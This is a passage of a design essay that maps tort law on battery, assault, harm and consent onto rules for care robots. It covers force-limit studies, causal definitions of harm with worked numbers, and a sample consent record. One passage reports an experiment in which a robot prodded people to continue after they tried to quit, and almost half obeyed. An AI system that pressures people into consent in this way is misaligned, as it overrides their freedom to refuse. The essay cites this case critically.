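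The older Restatement's test for offence refers to an ordinary person who is "not unduly sensitive as to his personal dignity", and the contact must also be one that the social customs of the time and place do not warrant. Open Casebook's *Assault and Battery* reprints this explanation from *Wishnatsky v. Huey*, a North Dakota case in which a paralegal opened the door to an office where two lawyers were talking. One of the lawyers pushed the door shut, pushing the paralegal back into the hall with it. The paralegal lost his claim for battery. The American Law Institute's 2015 draft, *Battery*, uses almost the same facts as an example of conduct that is rude but not offensive enough to be battery.

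A robot could record something about each of the draft's four factors:

| Factor | What matters in law | What a robot could record |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | strangers, coworkers, friends or family; their ages | whether it knows the person, and in what role |
| Setting | workplace, public place or private place | its location and who else is present |
| Manner | slight or forceful, once or repeatedly, on the body or not | body part, force, duration and number of touches |
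| Motive | malice, or a purpose to harm or offend | the goal behind the movement and what it told the person |

Recording the factors is much easier than weighing them. In a 2004 Alabama case that the American Law Institute cites, a worker alleged that her supervisor had forcefully grabbed or jerked her arm during a dispute about lateness. The supervisor said she had only reached for the arm to lead her into an office. The court left a jury to decide whether the contact was offensive. A robot's force log could show which account was accurate, but someone would still have to decide whether a pull of that strength, by a boss during an argument, offends a reasonable sense of dignity. A strong grip isn't always offensive. The American Law Institute's *Sixth Circuit Cites Torts Restatement in Battery Opinion* (2017) describes a decision that year in which a federal appeals court found no battery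 where a dean had allegedly grabbed and squeezed a law professor's shoulder, even though the professor claimed a lifelong injury.

A program that gives each factor points and adds them up would probably go wrong, because one fact can outweigh all the others. For example, a tap on the buttocks is offensive however light it is and however innocent the reason. The law has a few firm rules. Any sexual contact without consent is offensive, and so is surgery that goes beyond what the patient agreed to. A designer could add a rule that the robot never touches the breasts, buttocks or genitals without express consent, and use points, if at all, only for contact with other parts of the body, such as the shoulders and elbows.

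Motive is harder to transfer to a machine. In one of the draft's examples, a three-year-old in his mother's arms deliberately touches a stranger's breast on the subway, and the contact is not offensive because it has no sexual purpose. A robot has no sexual purposes either, so a programmer who copied this reasoning would allow it to do the same. Yet in the example of the tap on the buttocks, the contact is offensive without any sexual purpose. The toddler probably escapes liability because people make allowances for toddlers, and there is little reason to think they would do so for a robot.

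According to the draft's notes, the actor's motives matter to whether a contact is offensive only if the other person learns of them. What a robot tells the person therefore matters at least as much as the goal recorded in its log.

Standards of offence also change. The American Law Institute observes that smoking a cigar in a small office next to an employee is more likely to count as an offensive contact now than it was 40 years ago. Abraham and White (2023), in *The Offensiveness Torts*, likewise argue that what these torts treat as wrongdoing depends on the cultural context. A robot's rules for offence would thus need to specify the place and date they apply to, and someone would need to revise them.

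### What people accept from a robot

*Touched by a Robot* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2011) reports an early experiment on robot-initiated touch, in which a robotic nurse touched and wiped the forearms of 56 people. The robot told some people that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them, and it warned only some of them before the touch. The movement was the same every time. People reacted fairly well on average, but significantly better when the robot said it was cleaning, which supports the legal view that perceived motive matters. Unexpectedly, people also tended to react better without a warning, although that result was inconclusive. A designer who adds an announcement before every touch to be polite may therefore be making the touch less welcome.

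*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 98 adults aged 32 to 77, 49 of whom reported a disability, about touch across the whole body. Participants looked at a sketch of a soft, inflated, human-shaped home helper. On a map of 37 body regions, which left out fingers and toes, they marked where they would be comfortable with its touch for each of three purposes: practical assistance, emergencies and sympathy. They selected the arms and hands most often, 779 times in total. For practical assistance, they also favoured the upper and lower back, especially where they would need firm support. Few people selected the buttocks or genitals for any purpose.

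The team then turned these choices into a maximum force for each part of the body:

```
f_max = 0.7 · f_pain · S
```

The pain limit *f_pain* comes from an earlier biomechanical study, and 0.7 is a safety margin. *S* is the number of times people selected that part of the body, divided by the number for the most popular part. If the pain limit were 100 newtons for a part that people selected half as often as the most popular one, the robot could press with up to 35 newtons. For a part that nobody selected, the maximum would be zero.

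The robot also needs to handle several contacts at once. When it reaches across someone in bed to wipe an arm, its own arm may rest on her abdomen and shoulder, and easing the force on one can increase the force on the other. PrioriTouch ranks body parts. Its controller first keeps the force on the top-ranked part within the maximum, then uses any remaining freedom of movement for the next one. If the person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers the maximum for the abdomen slightly and moves away. It tries different rankings in a simulation of the robot and the person, then continues with the one it has learned. The simulation took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the estimates improved.

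In simulated bed baths, this method exceeded the force maximums significantly less often than a fixed ranking or one that always put the worst violation first. Eight people without visible mobility problems also tried it, and seven preferred it to the worst-first method. On average, they rated it 4.82 out of 5 for comfort and 4.65 for safety, compared with 4.65 and 4.59 for the worst-first method, which is weak evidence of a real difference in either. Task performance improved more, from 2.53 to 3.06. In a separate test, 10 of 11 people preferred describing how a contact felt to giving a number in newtons, which is relevant to any robot that has to take complaints.

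PrioriTouch is a sensible way to make assistance more comfortable, but its map of average comfort can't serve as a test of dignity. The formula permits more force where more people accept being touched. If few people want a robot to touch their buttocks, the formula still lets the robot touch them there gently, and a gentle touch may be more offensive than a firm one. The average also hides disagreement, so if half the participants reject a touch, the formula allows it at half strength for everyone.

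The map covers the purpose of a touch and its place on the body, but it omits most of the other legal factors, such as who else is in the room or whether the robot has already repeated the touch several times. It can also be too strict. A patient who cannot wash herself may need a carer to wash her genitals. If she agrees, this is ordinary nursing, even if few people selected that region when asked about an imaginary robot.

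A more detailed survey would not settle what is reasonable. Many patients may fear catching HIV from a certain contact with a doctor, but courts have refused to treat the contact as offensive if the fear has no medical basis. Popular opinion is evidence of social norms, but a jury or judge can reject it. PrioriTouch also treats its force maximums as goals to trade off against each other, so the robot may exceed a low-ranked one. A designer would have to put a legal prohibition outside the ranking so the controller could not trade it away.

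### People who are unusually sensitive

Some people object strongly to contact that most people would accept. The Restatement of 1965 left open whether such contact is battery when the actor knows about the objection. Under the American Law Institute's 2015 draft, it is battery if the actor knows that the contact will be highly offensive to that person. In the draft's main example, a woman tells her surgeon before a Caesarean section that her religion forbids any man but her husband to touch her while she is unclothed. The surgeon agrees and informs the staff in writing. A male nurse who thinks the preference foolish assists anyway, and he is liable.

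In another example, Bella puts a harmless butterfly on the neck of a coworker she knows is terrified of butterflies. In a third, a caterer knowingly serves pork to a wedding guest whose religion forbids it. The draft required actual knowledge of the person's sensitivity, so failing to notice it was not enough for liability. It also exempted cases in which avoiding the contact would be unduly burdensome or liability would violate public policy. A hospital need not reorganise its staff to meet a request for female nurses only, and nobody has to honour a patient's refusal to be touched by nurses of a certain race.

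The vote for this rule was very close. Opponents objected that courts had not explicitly supported it and that it might make too many people liable, and the institute agreed to reconsider the section. The 2017 version, which The ALI Adviser published, made either knowledge or a purpose to offend sufficient. At that year's meeting, members voted to remove the knowledge option, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Under the draft they approved in 2019, the actor must both know that the contact is highly offensive to the other person and have that offence as the "primary purpose".

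Simons had recommended the knowledge rule and thought it more honest. He reports that members preferred to handle the caterer's case by reading "reasonable" flexibly. They took the same view of a man who kisses his partner knowing that she objects to kissing before an engagement. They did not want Bella to be liable for the butterfly unless she meant to cause offence.

Members approved the 2019 wording subject to editorial changes, so a designer should take the exact rule from the published volume. The drafts are still useful for comparison, because each would have a robot remember different things:

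| Version | When the contact is offensive | What the robot would remember |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | the actor knows it will be highly offensive | each person's known objections, for as long as she may meet the robot |
| 2017 proposal | the actor knows this, or has the purpose to offend | the objections, and the robot's own goal for each touch |
| 2019 | the actor knows this and primarily aims to offend | mainly the robot's own goal |

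Under the 2015 rule, the robot would need a record such as "Donna: nothing on the neck", and would have to check it before each touch. The record must last, because in the Caesarean example the operation took place a month after the staff received the note. Where possible, the robot should store the objection without the reason, since a leaked list of patients' religions and past traumas would be dangerous. But because knowledge of an objection creates liability under this rule, a manufacturer has a reason to build a robot that doesn't retain objections.

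Such records are worth keeping even under the 2019 rule, although hardly any robot will have causing offence as its primary purpose, so this part of the test would almost always return "not offensive". If the caterer is liable because what he knew counts under a flexible standard of reasonableness, then a robot's knowledge of an objection may also matter under the ordinary dignity test. The objection is also strong evidence that the person does not consent. The 2015 version, with its exception for undue burdens, is probably the better design rule, because a robot can usually avoid someone's neck easily.

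### Threatened contact

A robot can wrong someone without touching them. In tort law, assault means intentionally making another person expect an imminent harmful or offensive contact, so carelessly frightening someone does not qualify. Under the Restatement rule that LSU Law's *Intentional Torts Study Guide* reproduces, an actor commits assault if they intended either the contact or the expectation of it, and the other person did expect it.

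Suppose a robot's arm swings towards a woman's face at 1 metre per second and stops 5 centimetres short. The predicate "this movement will touch a person" is false throughout, and the robot may have calculated correctly that it could stop in time. But the woman doesn't know that, and when the hand is half a metre away, as far as she can see, it will reach her in half a second.

A design rule for threatened contact has to predict what the person will expect as well as what the robot will do. A reasonable proxy for that expectation would combine the time to contact, assuming the robot keeps moving as it is, with whether the person can see it moving. Average reactions are an imperfect guide because a victim of assault can recover damages even if a reasonable person would not have expected the contact, according to the American Law Institute.

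In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) consider the problem from the perspective of a person frightened by a robot. American law generally allows proportionate self-defence when a person reasonably believes, even mistakenly, that physical harm is imminent. A robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so a person may be justified in destroying it even to prevent a fairly minor injury. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies state publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's survival.

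They illustrate the danger with three invented encounters in which the robot follows accepted rules of navigation. In the first, a robot trails quietly behind someone walking home alone at night, keeps what it treats as a safe distance, and then speeds up to pass. In the second, a person is trying to read the numbers on passing buses while a robot tries to stay in the middle of his field of view, which is supposed to make its intentions clear. In the third, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and alarms them by suddenly sitting down, which is its "safe mode".

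Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-defence would be justified in all three cases, which seems too confident. They say that harm must be happening or about to happen, and a robot that stays in someone's view at a bus stop is a weak example of that. They also argue that the legal threshold for self-defence should be lower against robots than against people, because people have no settled expectations of how robots behave, but they cite no court that has adopted this view. Their advice about movement doesn't depend on this view, because a robot that frightens people is badly designed whether or not they may lawfully hit it.

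Copying human manners may not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more trustworthy when it approached quickly, but a human more trustworthy when he approached slowly. They recommend looking for robot movements that people interpret consistently, studying how reactions differ between groups, and writing standards for bystanders who have never used a robot. They point out that existing standards for industrial and care robots do not cover such people.

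In *Rowe v. United States*, a man kicked another and then stepped back. The court treated the step as a sign that he had withdrawn from the fight, which restored his right to self-defence. People have no equivalent sign that a robot has withdrawn. Digit 5 may also sit down to avoid a collision, and a stranger could misread that as easily as the safe mode in the third example. Backing away slowly might be clearer, if the robot first checks that nobody is behind it.

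## Deciding when a painful or protective contact counts as harm

A robot that relied on force limits alone would misjudge four kinds of situation. The limits don't cover pain deep inside a joint, such as the pain a rehabilitation robot causes when it stretches a patient's stiff shoulder, which may restore movement. If a delivery robot shoves a woman out of the path of a car and she falls and breaks her arm, the limits would probably forbid the shove. They would allow the robot to stand by while the car hits her, because it wouldn't touch anyone. They would probably also forbid a care robot from gripping a man's forearm hard enough to bruise it, even if the grip prevents a fall.

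### Worse off than what?

To harm someone is, roughly, to leave her worse off, and "worse" needs a baseline. A designer could compare her condition with how she was before the contact, with how she would have been if the robot had done nothing, or with what she was owed. The choice changes the answer in all four situations:

| | Before the contact | Had the robot done nothing | What the person was owed |
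|---|---|---|---|
| Painful stretch | worse today, perhaps better next month | better, if the joint recovers | harmed if a competent physiotherapist would have stretched less |
| Shove, broken arm | worse | better, if the car would have hit her | harmed if a careful rescuer would have spared the arm |
| Firm grip, bruise | slightly worse | better, if he would have fallen | harmed if a looser grip was enough |
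| Standing by | worse once the car hits her | no different | harmed if the robot had a duty to help |

The easiest baseline for a robot is the person's condition before the contact, because its sensors can record that condition and compare it with the one afterward. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), published in *Law and Philosophy*, defends a historical baseline of this kind. But this baseline leaves out what would have happened without the contact, such as an approaching car hitting the person. It can also make a good treatment look harmful when the treatment only slows a patient's decline.

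*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from what it calls the predominant account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This test considers the car, but the robot now has to work out what would have happened if it had not acted.

What a person is owed depends on custom and duty. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a diner who decides not to tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, he arguably harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, he merely fails to do the waiter a favour. Similarly, a swimming pool's lifeguard robot may harm a drowning swimmer by not helping, while a delivery robot that happens to be passing may only fail to do the swimmer a favour.

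### Two formal definitions

Both groups define harm with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, such as "the robot shoves" and "the arm breaks", with an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes. Background variables, such as how brittle the woman's bones are, get their values from outside the model and may have probabilities attached. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly. To find what a different action would have caused, the modeller replaces the action's value, keeps the background variables and the other equations unchanged, and recomputes the outcome. The comparison therefore keeps the woman, the brittleness of her bones and the driver the same.

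Richens and colleagues compare an action *a* with a default action. For an action the robot has not yet taken, their definitions come to this:

```
harm(a)     =  E[ max(0, U(default) − U(a)) ]
benefit(a)  =  E[ max(0, U(a) − U(default)) ]

benefit(a) − harm(a)  =  E[U(a)] − E[U(default)]
```

*U* is the utility of the outcome to the person affected, and *E* is the probability-weighted average over all background situations. The program computes both outcomes within each situation before averaging, so one person's gain cannot hide another's loss.

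Beckers and colleagues use a default utility *d* in place of a default action. An action *a* with outcome *o* harms a person if there is an alternative *a′* that meets these conditions:

```
H1   u(o) < d
H2   a rather than a′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′
H3   a′ would really have turned out at least as well as o
```

H1 and H2 are enough for harm, and "strict harm" also requires H3. "Caused" is broader here than "it would not have happened otherwise", because the modeller may hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the action. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still counts as the cause of his death when the modeller holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him.

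The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022; expanded version 2026), measures harm as `max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))` and takes the largest value over all the alternatives.

### The shove, worked through

Suppose the robot can either shove the woman or stand by. The car will fail to stop in time with probability 0.9. If the robot shoves her, she falls and breaks her arm with probability 0.3, whatever the car does. Her utility is 1 if she is unhurt, 0.8 if she breaks her arm and 0 if the car hits her.

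```
Struck  =  CarFailsToStop ∧ ¬Shove
Broken  =  Shove ∧ BadFall
```

The expected utility of the shove is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and that of standing by is 0.1.

On the account of Richens and colleagues, with standing by as the default, the shove does harm only if the car would have stopped and she falls badly. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the loss to her is 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.006. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846. If there were no chance that the car would stop, the expected harm would be zero, even if her arm were certain to break.

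If the default is instead a careful pull that always leaves her unhurt, the shove's expected harm rises to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Standing by, which could do no harm when it was the default, now has an expected harm of 0.9.

Suppose that the car would not have stopped and that the arm did break. Under the definition that uses a default utility, if the default is to be unhurt (*d* = 1), H1 holds because 0.8 is less than 1. H2 also holds, because with "Struck" fixed at its actual value, false, she would have been unhurt without the shove, so the shove caused the broken arm. The shove therefore harmed her, but did not strictly harm her, because standing by would really have been worse.

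Beckers and colleagues reach the same result for a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its passenger Bob, to avoid a worse crash. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and he would then have found a way out. If he is right, and the modeller adds "alert Bob" to the car's options, the harm becomes strict, just as the harm from the shove does when the careful pull is added.

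| Default | Expected harm of the shove | Expected harm of standing by |
|---|---|---|
| Action: stand by | 0.006 | 0 |
| Action: careful pull | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Utility: unhurt (1) | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Utility: alive with a broken arm (0.8) | 0 | 0.72 |

The two accounts agree exactly when both take "she ends up unhurt" as the default, so most of the disagreement in the table comes from the choice of default rather than the mathematics. The choice of variables also matters. If the programmer leaves out "Struck" and computes the outcome directly from the shove, there is nothing to hold fixed, and the shove no longer counts as harm whenever the car would not have stopped.

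Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because it lets two parties in a dispute see exactly where they differ. A court can hear that dispute afterwards, but someone has to set a robot's default before the car arrives.

### Least harm or most benefit

If the default is standing by, then standing by has the least expected harm and shoving has the most expected benefit. A robot that only minimised harm compared with doing nothing would never have a reason to act. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection with an example from Richens and colleagues. A disease kills half of its untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, while a risky drug cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either drug, 80 per cent of patients survive.

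If the default is "no treatment", the mild drug harms nobody and the risky drug harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues get 16 and 20 per cent because they also count patients who die on the mild drug but would have lived on the risky one. They object to the "no treatment" default because it implies that a doctor who never treats anyone does no harm.

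The objection is strong against a rule that only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues propose maximising expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ measures how averse to harm the agent should be. With their numbers, treating nobody scores higher than the risky drug only if λ is above 3. In the traffic example, the robot would stand by only if λ exceeded 140.

The firm grip is harder to judge. Suppose the man's utility is 0.98 with a bruise and 0.4 after a fall. A robot that maximises expected utility will grab him whenever the chance of a fall is above about 1 in 30, so at that threshold it bruises 29 steady people for each fall it prevents. With λ set to 10, it grabs him only when the chance is above 27.5 per cent. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a related measure into the training of AI systems. Its "harm rate" is the proportion of people who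 do worse under an action that is better on average, which would be nearly everyone if the robot grabbed at the 1 in 30 threshold.

*Quantifying Harm* gives a more reasonable example of a conflict between harm and benefit. Medication keeps a patient stable with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her completely, with a utility of 1, but has a 10 per cent risk of killing her, so its expected utility is 0.9. Suppose she has become used to life on the medication, so that 0.5 is a sensible default. The medication then has an expected harm of 0 and surgery 0.05, so minimising expected harm favours the medication even though surgery has the higher expected utility. If the default is full health, the medication's expected harm is 0.5 and surgery's is 0.1, so surgery is better on both measures. A rehabilitation robot would have the same choice between gentle exercises that preserve what a shoulder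 can do and a hard stretch that might free it or tear a tendon.

Avoiding harm can also mean giving up very little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their rule to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect by only 2 per cent. A robot can vary a stretch as finely as a doctor can vary a dose, but measurements would be needed to show whether the last few degrees of a stretch also add much harm for little benefit.

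### The outcome nobody observes

Traffic records could show how often drivers stop in time, and tests could show how often people fall badly after a shove. Neither shows what would have happened to this woman if the robot had left her alone. The figure of 0.006 also depends on the assumption that the car and the fall are independent, but a wet road, for example, makes the driver less likely to stop and the woman more likely to slip. Without that assumption, the same probabilities are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.02.

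Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, face this problem with robot arms that push and grasp objects. Their system infers the masses and friction in a scene, predicts the result of each candidate movement under those same conditions, and rejects a change of plan if it is too likely to do worse than the current plan. They count only a worse result on the task as harm. They show that recorded data determine the average effect of switching plans but not how often a switch does worse, so that frequency has to come from the causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to an AI agent's internal model, so a robot whose model wrongly predicts that the car will stop will compute a low harm for standing by.

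Some statisticians would drop the counterfactual comparison within each situation and maximise expected utility alone. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome of interest is death, a counterfactual rule will generally let more people die, because any rule that departs from maximising survival saves fewer people. Those who favour a harm penalty accept these extra deaths to avoid killing patients who would have recovered on their own.

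On the other side, Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions and actual outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the system retrains there. An action is needlessly harmful if another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Penalising broken arms in the robot's objective therefore isn't enough to rule out needless harm. But the theorem guarantees only that such a change exists, and doesn't show how often a robot would meet one.

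Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a different flaw using three invented options for tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to the option that harms fewer people than the current one would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment. All three options have the same average utility.

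A robot choosing among three ways to catch someone could compare them two at a time and find the first less harmful than the second, the second less harmful than the third, and the third less harmful than the first. Comparing every hold with one fixed default avoids this cycle because each hold gets a single score, but the designer still has to choose the default. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), which separates the harm an action does through different chains of causes, concludes that there is often no single correct notion of harm and recommends consulting the people affected.

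### Keeping the broken arm on the record

If a rescuer breaks someone's arm while pulling them out of a car's path, the law of battery treats the broken arm as bodily harm, whatever the car would have done. The rescuer escapes liability through the principle of necessity. Lord Goff (1989), in a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, wrote that a man who forcibly drags another from the path of a vehicle "commits no wrong". The same principle may cover a surgeon who amputates an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from a train wreck, even though amputation is clearly harmful. For a painful stretch, the excuse is normally the patient's consent.

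The formal accounts tend to offset the injury against the worse one it prevents. If the default is standing by and the car will not stop, the shove's harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues keep some trace of the injury by distinguishing harm from strict harm. Richens and colleagues can recover it by measuring "direct" harm, which leaves out the shove's effect on the collision and counts the broken arm at its full 0.2.

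But the modeller has to decide when to measure direct harm. Richens and colleagues apply this measure to a thief who steals one dollar and thereby stops a second thief from stealing two. They don't apply it to someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, although both stories have the same causal model. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets the modeller tailor the result.

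The law separates harm from justification, which suits a robot better than offsetting a contact's harm against its benefits. The predicate "Harmful" would record direct harm, meaning what the contact is likely to do to the body, and a separate test would determine whether something justifies it. If a robot shoves someone out of a car's path and breaks their arm, an X-ray can confirm the break, but nobody can confirm that the driver would have failed to brake, so the two belong in separate entries. A robot that logs the shove as harmless also has no reason to call an ambulance. Offsetting would also make a helpful stretch count as harmless even when the patient has refused it, so only the much less certain test for offence would account for the refusal.

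The formulas are useful when a shove and a careful pull would both be lawful, because the legal definition doesn't help the robot choose between them. With the formulas, the robot can weigh an injury against the danger it averts and find the gentlest movement that works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls the causal definition of harm an appealing starting point for a safety specification that a program could verify against a model of the world. For a robot, that specification would belong in the justification test.

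### Standing by

Both formal accounts can express the duty to help that battery law lacks, but they have trouble with omissions. If standing by is the default action, it can never count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues see the same defect in medicine, where a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient but has also taken the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and using it doesn't imply moral approval. To find out what the drug itself did, one can compare giving it with giving no drug.

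They also give a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The rival definition holds fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired. On that assumption a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's inaction as harm, although nothing he could have done would have saved the man. A robot's duty to help should therefore depend on whether helping would really have made a difference.

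Researchers have implemented simple versions of such a duty. *On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots* (2018) describes a humanoid upper-body robot that estimates the risk of a collision between a person and a moving object and blocks the object if it can, even when busy with another task. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) recounts an experiment that used Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics. When the program predicts that a person is heading for a dangerous spot, it generates points where the robot could intercept her and gives priority to those that keep her furthest from the danger.

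Neither rule limits how many robots may respond. Lord Goff excluded "officious" help, including help given when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act. A duty to rescue would need a similar clause to prevent, for example, three delivery robots from all grabbing the same pedestrian.

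## Recording and checking consent that a person has expressed

Care robots will mostly make ordinary contacts, such as washing a woman's back or guiding her arm into a sleeve, and will seldom need to rescue anyone. The ordinary contacts are lawful mainly because the woman agrees to them. If she says yes or no aloud or with a clear gesture, the robot can record her answer and check each planned contact against it.

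### What makes consent valid

Actual consent, as Simons explains in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, is a person's willingness to permit the contact, whether or not she wants it. Someone who puts up with a long kiss on the cheek from an oblivious aunt has consented. So has a care home resident who would rather have breakfast first but lets the robot wash her.

Willingness is a state of mind, and Simons thinks it counts even if the person never communicates it. In one example, an escape artist named Harry announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. Penn, an envious magician who hasn't heard the announcement, walks by at that time and punches him. On Simons's view, Penn is not liable for battery because Harry was willing. The 1965 Restatement similarly excuses a surgeon who removes a patient's tonsils during a nose operation if the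 patient wanted them out but forgot to mention it. Simons finds that example troubling because excusing the surgeon would give doctors less reason to ask.

A robot's designer has the same reason to disregard unspoken willingness, and the robot could not detect it anyway. Expressed consent therefore has to serve as the proxy. It comes with further conditions, which the American Law Institute's 2019 draft groups under scope, revocation, capacity, duress and substantial mistake. A robot can check part of each one:

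| Condition | What a robot could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | her words and gestures, and whether they answer its question | whether she means them |
| Scope | whether the action, body part and time match her answer | what she pictured when she answered |
| Capacity | whether a clinician has assessed her recently, and whether she can repeat the plan | how well she can weigh the decision |
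| No duress | its own conduct, such as repeated requests | a relative's threat the night before |
| No substantial mistake | whether what it told her was true | what she believes |
| Power to withdraw | whether it heard "stop" and ended the contact | a refusal she is afraid to voice |

The robot itself may pressure people to consent. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which people did menial tasks and knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some explained that they didn't think the robot could respond to anything unexpected. A court would probably not call such prodding duress, and the experiment did not involve touch. But a care robot that answers every "no" with "are you sure?" would obtain some consents that mean very little. A designer can limit how often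 the robot asks again and forbid it to argue.

Justia's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent*, a model instruction for California juries, quotes the older Restatement's rule on mistakes. A substantial mistake about the nature of the contact, or about how much harm to expect, makes consent ineffective for the unexpected part, but only if the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation. A program can therefore compare what the robot told someone with what it is about to do. If the robot offered to "freshen her up" but plans a full wash, it should correct itself before starting.

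### A record for washing and dressing

Suppose Ruth, who is 81, needs help in the morning. At 7:29 the robot asks whether it may wash her face, arms and back and then help her into a blouse, and she says yes. The robot could store this:

```
person       Ruth
given by     Ruth
robot        Care-2
actions      wash, dry, help into blouse
regions      face, arms, back
time         07:30 to 08:15 today
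conditions   bathroom door closed
exclusions   hair
delegate     no
status       active
evidence     spoken "yes" to a full question, 07:29
```

The exclusion comes from something Ruth said last week, and the condition from her care plan. For each planned contact, the program works down three lines and stops at the first that applies:

```
no        if  refused ∨ withdrawn ∨ excluded
yes       if  active ∧ right person ∧ right robot ∧ listed action
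              ∧ listed region ∧ within the time ∧ conditions met
unknown   otherwise
```

The robot checks for refusal first so that nothing it checks later can outweigh it. It also treats "no" and "unknown" differently. If the record doesn't mention Ruth's feet, the robot may ask about them, but it shouldn't keep asking about her hair once she has said no.

The robot's question determines much of what "yes" means. *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) describes a maître d' who walks up to a restaurant guest and says, "May I?" The guest extends his arms and the maître d' takes his coat, although neither of them has mentioned a coat. The same gesture would not have given the maître d' permission to pat the guest down. People infer this from the setting, but a robot is safer naming the action and the body part, even if it sounds a little stiff.

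Sarathy and colleagues sort the signals people give into five types, which they illustrate with a waiter about to refill a glass. A cue can grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now, revoke it, or attach a condition, as when the guest will accept only a 1991 Argentinian Malbec. They propose the types as a starting point for research and report no test of them on a robot. Applied to Ruth's record, they give:

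| What happens | Type of cue | Change to the record | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth says "yes" | granting | status becomes active | starts washing |
| Ruth says "not yet" | withholding | status stays pending | leaves, and asks again later |
| Ruth says "stop" during the wash | revoking | status becomes withdrawn | ends the contact |
| Ruth says "only my arms" | conditional, roughly | face and back move to exclusions | washes her arms |
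| The robot notices long fingernails | none | none | asks before cutting them |

When a person answers "not yet," the robot may ask again later, but it may not treat the delay as consent. A programmer can easily get this wrong by setting a 10-minute timer and having the robot start the wash when it runs out.

When Ruth says "stop", she may be objecting to the whole wash or only to the temperature of the water, or she may be talking to the television. The robot should assume she means everything it is doing and then ask, because an unnecessary pause delays her by only a few seconds. If she is leaning on the robot at that moment, it has to keep her upright as it ends the contact.

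Sarathy and colleagues point out that a plain "no" denies consent if the person had not given it and revokes consent if she had. The robot must not touch her in either case, but it should log whether the "no" was a denial or a revocation, because the contacts Ruth allowed before she changed her mind were lawful. Under the 2019 draft, actual consent doesn't extend to past conduct, so if the robot touches Ruth before she agrees and she then says "oh, go on", that first touch still happened without her actual consent.

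"Only my arms" fits the five types badly because it grants one thing and refuses two others. A program that had to choose a single label might choose "granting" and continue with her face. The program would do better to translate each sentence into changes to the fields and use the label only in the log, if at all.

Whether the robot may cut her fingernails depends on the scope of her consent. Under the same draft, consent covers conduct that is not substantially different in nature from what the person was willing to permit. Drying an arm that the robot has just washed probably qualifies, so the robot doesn't need to ask about "dry" separately. Cutting nails does not qualify, because it brings a blade to her fingers. No sensor measures "substantially different", so the designer has to list in advance which steps belong to each task. The steps should not be too small, since, as Sarathy and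 colleagues note, asking an elderly person to approve every motor movement would itself be a burden.

Lawyers still disagree about how strict such rules should be between people. The abstract of Simons's 2026 article, posted on LexBlog, treats "no means no" and "only yes means yes" as open questions in the law of sexual conduct. Part of the difficulty is deciding when to hold a person liable afterwards. A robot's designer doesn't have that problem and can adopt both rules for intimate washing, though the robot will sometimes refuse needlessly because a patient nods instead of speaking and the camera misses it.

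### Passing consent from one robot to another

Ruth's record names one robot and forbids delegation. *The Scope of Consent* illustrates this default with a woman who lets one person into her home. Her consent does not allow anyone else to enter, or allow her visitor to kiss her. But hospitals and care homes will want robots to share work. Ruth may not care whether Care-2 or an identical Care-3 washes her back, but she may care very much if a remote operator watches through Care-3's camera.

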